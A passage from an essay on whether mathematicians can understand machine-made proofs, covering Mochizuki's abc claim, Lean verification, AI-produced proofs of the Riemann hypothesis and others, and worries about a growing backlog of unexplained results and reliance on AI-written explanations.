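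Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture comes closest to a case where unfamiliar concepts prevent experts from understanding a proof. The conjecture concerns how the prime factors of two numbers relate to those of their sum. In 2012 he released about 500 pages that relied on his own theory and vocabulary, and most experts understood little of them. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in 2018 and concluded that an essential step had a gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood. A journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists remained unconvinced.

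Mochizuki has the same kind of brain as his readers, so an author and his readers can fail to understand each other even when they are equally intelligent. In 2018, mathematicians couldn't agree whether his readers had missed something or his proof was wrong, and there was no machine-checked version to settle the matter. By contrast, they had good reason to believe the Riemann proof before they understood it.

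Mathematicians can lose track of their own proofs too. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze found one of his proofs so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was correct, so he asked Lean users to check it, and they confirmed that it was.

### A backlog or lasting dependence

Some mathematicians expect people to work through the unread proofs of 2026 eventually. In WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha predicts that the community can reduce the Riemann proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. The accounts that appeared within two weeks are close to the lower figure, although careful human review may take much longer than the writing did. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, doesn't think every reader needs to understand everything. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, while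 nobody understands the whole, "and that's fine".

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, is less relaxed. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. He compared such work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. Mathematicians often pursue hard problems for the methods they invent in solving them, and they may have less reason to look for those methods once they know the answer. Rubinstein's outline suggests that they can recover at least some of the methods afterwards.

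Park, writing in July, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, was more worried about losing the people who could work out how to understand such proofs. He argues that understanding is a capacity people build through years of practice, not a product like a proof. The nine mathematicians could explain the machine's answer to Erdős's question because they already had that training. American universities were cutting their doctoral programmes, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Park also wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that computers can check. He accepts that a valid proof may still answer a badly chosen question, so people would have to understand what to ask.

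Mathematicians could remain dependent on machines even if they were capable of understanding any given proof. Suppose the experts in a field can work through four major machine-made proofs a year and machines produce ten. The backlog will grow by six a year, and after a decade the field will have 60 true results that nobody can explain, although a team could have understood any one of them.

Machines can also help people digest a proof faster, as Claude did when it helped shorten its own. But a person still has to read the explanation, and unless she checks it against the proof, she has to trust the machine that wrote it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code for Yang–Mills, other groups began using AI agents to turn it into readable accounts. Readers can compare these versions, but they also have more pages to check.
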